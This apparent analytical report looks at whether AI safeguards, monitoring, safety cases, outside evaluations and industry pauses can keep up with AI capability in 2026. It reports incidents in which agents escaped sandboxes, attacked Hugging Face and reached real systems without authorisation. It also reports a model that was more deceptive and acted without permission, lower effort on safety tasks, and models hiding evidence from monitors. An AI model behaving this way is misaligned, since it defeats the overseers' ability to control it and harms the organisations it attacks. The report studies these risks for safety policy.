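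With layered safeguards, a modest change in how often each layer fails can greatly change how often they all fail together. If each of four layers fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a more capable system doubles each layer's failure rate to 20%, the combined rate rises sixteenfold, to 16 in 10,000. If developers instead halve each layer's rate to 5%, the combined rate falls sixteenfold, to 1 in 160,000.

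Multiplying the four rates is valid only for independent layers, and OpenAI's weren't independent in July. In general, the chance that layers A, B, C and D all fail is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

If these four chances are 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, all the layers fail together in 40 of 10,000 attempts, forty times as often as if they failed independently. The chances could easily rise in this way because a fault that monitors miss during training can survive into the finished model, and similar monitors will then probably miss it in use.

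One safeguard can also weaken another. If developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it may learn to leave out the evidence that monitors need. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Even when safeguards work better, the remaining failures may do more harm. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as systems gain capability and access. If failures became ten times rarer but ten times as harmful, the expected harm would not change.

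### Safety cases for training runs

In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model.

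The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check their training data, partly by hand, so that training doesn't reward cheating. They would measure how often a model recognises tests and set the rate at which further progress is blocked. They would test the sandbox by having versions of the model from the same training run attack it. They would keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can alert a person and pause the run automatically.

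OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. An aircraft maker can estimate the risk for a whole aircraft by testing how often each part fails, and the design then stays much the same for years. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates. New abilities can also appear in the middle of training, so a safety case written before a training run has to cover a system that doesn't exist yet.

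A safety case also applies only to the setting it was written for. An argument that depends on the training environment having no internet access doesn't apply once customers connect the model to their email. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

The requirement already has some practical effect. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job involving agents must have a link to an approved safety case. Control Room can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and it refuses all requests if it breaks down. This is a clear improvement on September's delay of about two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, and that decision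 may be slow. A link to an approved safety case also doesn't show that the argument in it is sound.

The commentator Zvi, writing about the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure they would be enough but thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. That seems fair. About two years passed between the 2024 proposal and OpenAI's first use of safety cases for all research with agents. If AI systems' time horizons doubled every four months, they would double about six times in that period. OpenAI can improve a monitor in weeks, but new rules for deciding whether a training run may continue have taken much longer.

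### Using AI for safety research

The optimistic case is stronger if AI can do alignment research in addition to monitoring logs. Developers have already automated parts of this research. OpenAI uses AI agents to try to provoke misaligned behaviour in its models, and its guidelines recommend using agents to help clean training data. Both tasks take up a lot of researchers' time.

AI will probably help improve safeguards most where people can check the results. An agent that attacks a sandbox either reaches the internet or doesn't, so developers can run thousands of attempts and reliably count the escapes. Alignment research has no such clear test, so an error can look like success. An overconfident AI doing this research might report that it had removed a fault from a model when it had only trained the model to pass the test for that fault.

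AI may therefore speed up some safeguards greatly and barely affect others. A developer would then have excellent sandboxes and fast alerts, but no better grounds for trusting its models than before. Whether safeguards kept up with AI systems would depend on the slowest essential safeguard.

The AI systems doing the research also have to try as hard on safeguards as on capabilities. GPT-6 Astra completed 10% of the items on safety tasks instead of 16%. If every model fell short by the same proportion, an AI system that doubled the speed of capability research would make safeguard research only 1.25 times as fast. In the example with C = 4 and S = 6, the margin would then last about 10 months, compared with 18 if both sped up equally. This is only an illustration, since a test of one model is weak evidence about future ones, and OpenAI may well correct the fault. Developers should still measure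 how much effort AI systems put into safety work before handing over more of it.

### Whether alignment could carry more of the weight

If control weakens, developers could try to compensate with better alignment, so that systems attempt harmful actions less often. If harmful attempts fell tenfold, monitors could miss ten times the share of them without letting more through. To count this in a safety case, though, developers need evidence that harmful attempts have really fallen.

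OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on tests, observations of real use and attempts by AI agents to provoke misconduct. Even if a model passes a million independent, realistic tests without a failure, developers can be only 95% confident that it fails fewer than about three times in a million. A model that performed 100 million tasks a day could still fail up to about 300 times a day. That rate might be tolerable for ordinary failures, but it might not be if even one of them was a successful attempt to disable the company's safeguards.

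OpenAI reports some encouraging evidence about how well tests predict real behaviour. Models that reasoned a lot about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests can help developers choose between two models even if they don't give the true rate of misbehaviour for either.

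Alignment can get worse from one model to the next, however, even when the developer hopes to improve it. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and went ahead without permission more often, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi. In this case, OpenAI found the problem in testing, before customers had the model.

A company can know about a fault without having fixed it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems. The models used motivated reasoning, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. They correspond to the known but unrepaired faults in EleutherAI's model.

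OpenAI argued in a 30 November essay that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. People who couldn't follow what such a system was doing would have trouble noticing if it had misunderstood them, and would depend on it to report the mistake.

Alignment can make developers less dependent on other safeguards, but it can't yet replace them. Much of the evidence that a model is aligned comes from monitoring its reasoning and actions, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Developers could come to rely more on alignment just as the evidence for it becomes weaker.

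### Checks by outside evaluators

A developer's estimate of its own safety margin is hard to trust, because the company earns money from releasing the model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced in November with four outside organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct faults.

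Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. They can also question the staff who did the work. This is much more access than Apollo had before the release of GPT-6 Astra, when it got three days to study the model. An earlier outside review found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which suggests that outsiders can find problems the company has missed.

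The arrangements differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it finds. OpenAI also links the agreements to its commitments under the voluntary White House accord. Access alone doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. Anthropic, for example, removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic plans a separate METR review of its security incidents.

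Outside assessments are also slow compared with how fast the systems they cover improve. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If capability doubles every four months, it rises by about half in that time, so a finding may be out of date when published. OpenAI calls the four agreements a first phase and plans longer embedded work. Evaluators who stay inside a company could follow a training run from the start and wouldn't have to relearn the company's systems for each new model.

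## Whether development can be slowed until safeguards catch up

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work on safety grounds, for 11 days to about six weeks at a time. They also released stronger models in the same months. Companies do sometimes pause, but so far mostly not for long enough to let safeguards catch up. No law requires them to wait, and a company that slows down alone can gain only about as much time as its lead over its rivals.

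### What a pause buys

In the invented race between capability and safeguards, capability doubles every four months (C = 4), safeguard strength doubles every six (S = 6), and the margin shrinks. Now suppose capability stops growing for p months while work on safeguards carries on. The date when the safeguards fail then moves back by

p × S / (S − C) months.

With these numbers, the time gained is three times the length of the pause if safeguard work continues, so a six-week pause would gain about four months. If safeguard work stops too, the pause gains only six weeks. A permanent slowdown does better than either, because the margin would stop shrinking if capability took six months to double instead of four.

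The formula assumes that time turns into safeguards at a steady rate, which people who oppose a pause have long doubted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that they had a point in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently. He compares studying the alignment of those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models show enough of what can go wrong to make extra time useful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for, including testing, better day-to-day operations and research into what happens inside models.

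Extra time helps with some of the work on safeguards. OpenAI found and fixed security flaws during an 11-day pause in September. Alignment is harder to schedule because nobody knows which fixes would be enough. A pause can also come too early to help, since researchers can't study a model that doesn't exist yet. The most useful delay for researchers is probably after a model finishes training and before anyone relies on it.

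### What the companies stopped and what they continued

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Work on less capable models |
| October | OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November |
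| November to at least January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Sales of existing models, and safety work |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures the company took in August. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach Critical, the top level for cyberattacks on its own risk scale. It then paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for more than two weeks. The company says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some safety research was evidently held up too, because OpenAI said it was moving that work into the new environments first.

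According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause once a model reached the Critical level, so in this case a promise affected what the company did. But the delay was short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

The September pause followed an agent's brief escape onto the internet and covered more of the company's work. The Tribune reports that OpenAI said its tests afterwards found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. OpenAI resumed training before it had finished reviewing what its agents had done since July. By late October, it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

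The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct in internal tests. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. By OpenAI's figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, so a customer could run about three times as many agents on such work for the same money. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, and that it is the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. Customers never received GPT-6.1 Astra, but they soon had a more capable model than the one they were already using.

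Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to pause work. In August it said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of that month it had disclosed partial pauses of its own, having halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

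Anthropic's larger step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic may extend it. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, including people who lead work on capabilities. Moving staff addresses the doubt about wasted time better than the delay does, because it increases the safeguard work done each month. But Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

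Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier the same month.

Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does little about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. A company can use an unreleased model for research, and the escapes of 2026 happened during training and testing, before any customer was involved. To address the loop, Anthropic has a separate rule that bars a new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14 (Parekh,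 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters).

The length of the wait before a new model can help build the next one matters a lot when models follow one another quickly. OpenAI's last two flagship releases were 75 days apart. If a company finishes a new model that often, a 14-day wait leaves each model 61 days to help build the next, a 60-day wait leaves 15, and a 90-day wait leaves none. Older models could still do the research during the wait, so progress would slow by much less than the share of days lost.

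### The calls to slow down

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they ask for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is for the ability to slow down later and doesn't commit anyone to slowing down now.

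In September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable and just as misaligned. He warned that such a swarm might soon take over the internet and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

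His plan has three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow development by itself. That step is meant to make the other two possible, since no company will hold back because of a promise it can't check. The second step may need government help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

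Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support too. In these replies, none of the three announced a limit on the speed of their own company's research.

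The governments that would have to take part were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, Alberto writes, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Neither government dismisses the danger entirely. The Korea Times reports that Trump accepted the need for some regulation and that Xi Jinping had warned in July against letting AI evade human control.

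### Why stopping alone may achieve little

The competition argument is that if one developer stops, its rivals will build the dangerous systems anyway, perhaps less carefully. The developer that stopped would lose its revenue, its influence over the rest of the industry and its access to the most advanced models for safety research, and the world would face the same risk slightly later.

Anthropic built this reasoning into its rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of powerful models under certain conditions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic weakened this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.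 A company has good reason not to promise a pause that it expects to achieve nothing, but if two companies were level and both followed this rule, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

If a company slows down alone, the time it can gain for its safeguards before its nearest rival catches up equals its lead. Suppose it leads by three months and slows to two-thirds of its old pace. It loses a month of its lead every three months, so the rival draws level after nine. By then the company has made six months' worth of progress, which gives its safeguards three extra months. Stopping completely would gain the same three months, but the rival would draw level after three months instead of nine. Once the rival catches up, its pace determines how quickly the most advanced systems are developed.

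In his November essay Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If those estimates are right, one US company can delay for a few months before its US rivals catch up, and all of them together can delay for six months to a year before Chinese companies do. The "year or two" Amodei hopes for is mostly out of reach unless China also slows down or the lead grows. He wants to protect the lead with tighter chip export controls and better defences against model theft.

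These figures could be too pessimistic because they assume that followers keep their speed when the leader slows. A follower that relies on copying the leader would slow down too. The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is further ahead of China than Amodei does and finds the objection less serious.

The competition argument also applies to only some of the risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an OpenAI evaluation, so OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the evaluation, whatever its rivals were doing. A company that pauses to repair its sandbox reduces the danger from its own models, even if not from anyone else's. The argument is much stronger for risks that arise no matter which company first builds a certain kind of system.

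Amodei replies that good practices spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise on evaluators fits this pattern. The evidence on speed is less encouraging. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, while its two main rivals were talking about pacing. Zvi objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so encourages the others to race as well.

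Many people in this position would slow down if they could be sure their rivals would too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, and said the leading companies would all have to join and show credibly that they were complying. The embedded evaluators are the first attempt to provide that proof within a company. Zvi says the evaluators haven't received the full access promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

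Amodei opposes a complete stop for reasons beyond competition. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks it can be done safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Zvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party, since his answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

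### What binds anyone

An essay in the defence and security publication War on the Rocks warns that the new calls could become "performative restraint", in which companies describe the danger, announce voluntary measures and keep the power to decide how fast to go. It compares them to the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause on powerful AI and was signed by thousands of people but did not lead to one. The companies have done more this time, since they have stopped some training. But they chose when to stop and when to restart, and Anthropic's February change shows that a company can rewrite its own commitments.

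The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, leaves that discretion in place because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In September the United States also announced an incident hotline and a continuing dialogue on AI with China. Neither yet restricts what a company in either country may build, though the hotline could help the two governments respond to an escape that crosses borders, and the talks might eventually lead to limits.

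Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in Europe or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The threat of losing European customers could make a company more careful before a release. It does much less to slow training, because a company could keep a model off the European market and still use it in its American laboratories to build the next one.

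Amodei now says that self-regulation is not enough. He wants Congress to require companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and to let regulators block training as well as releases. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency would set capability levels that companies could not pass without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no numbers. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

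The AI Futures Project thinks it may be good to begin with a domestic law, which could come sooner than a treaty, although its earlier scenario put international coordination first. A treaty is hard partly because compliance is difficult to verify. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what kind of model is being trained inside it.

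Even domestic laws take time. The EU needed more than three years to pass its AI Act. If capability doubled every four months, it would double nine times in three years. Democrats take control of the US Congress in January 2027, which may improve the prospects for a bill, but Trump could veto it. Congress would have to pass a bill, and an agency would have to write and enforce the rules, within about a year to affect the models that companies train before 2028.
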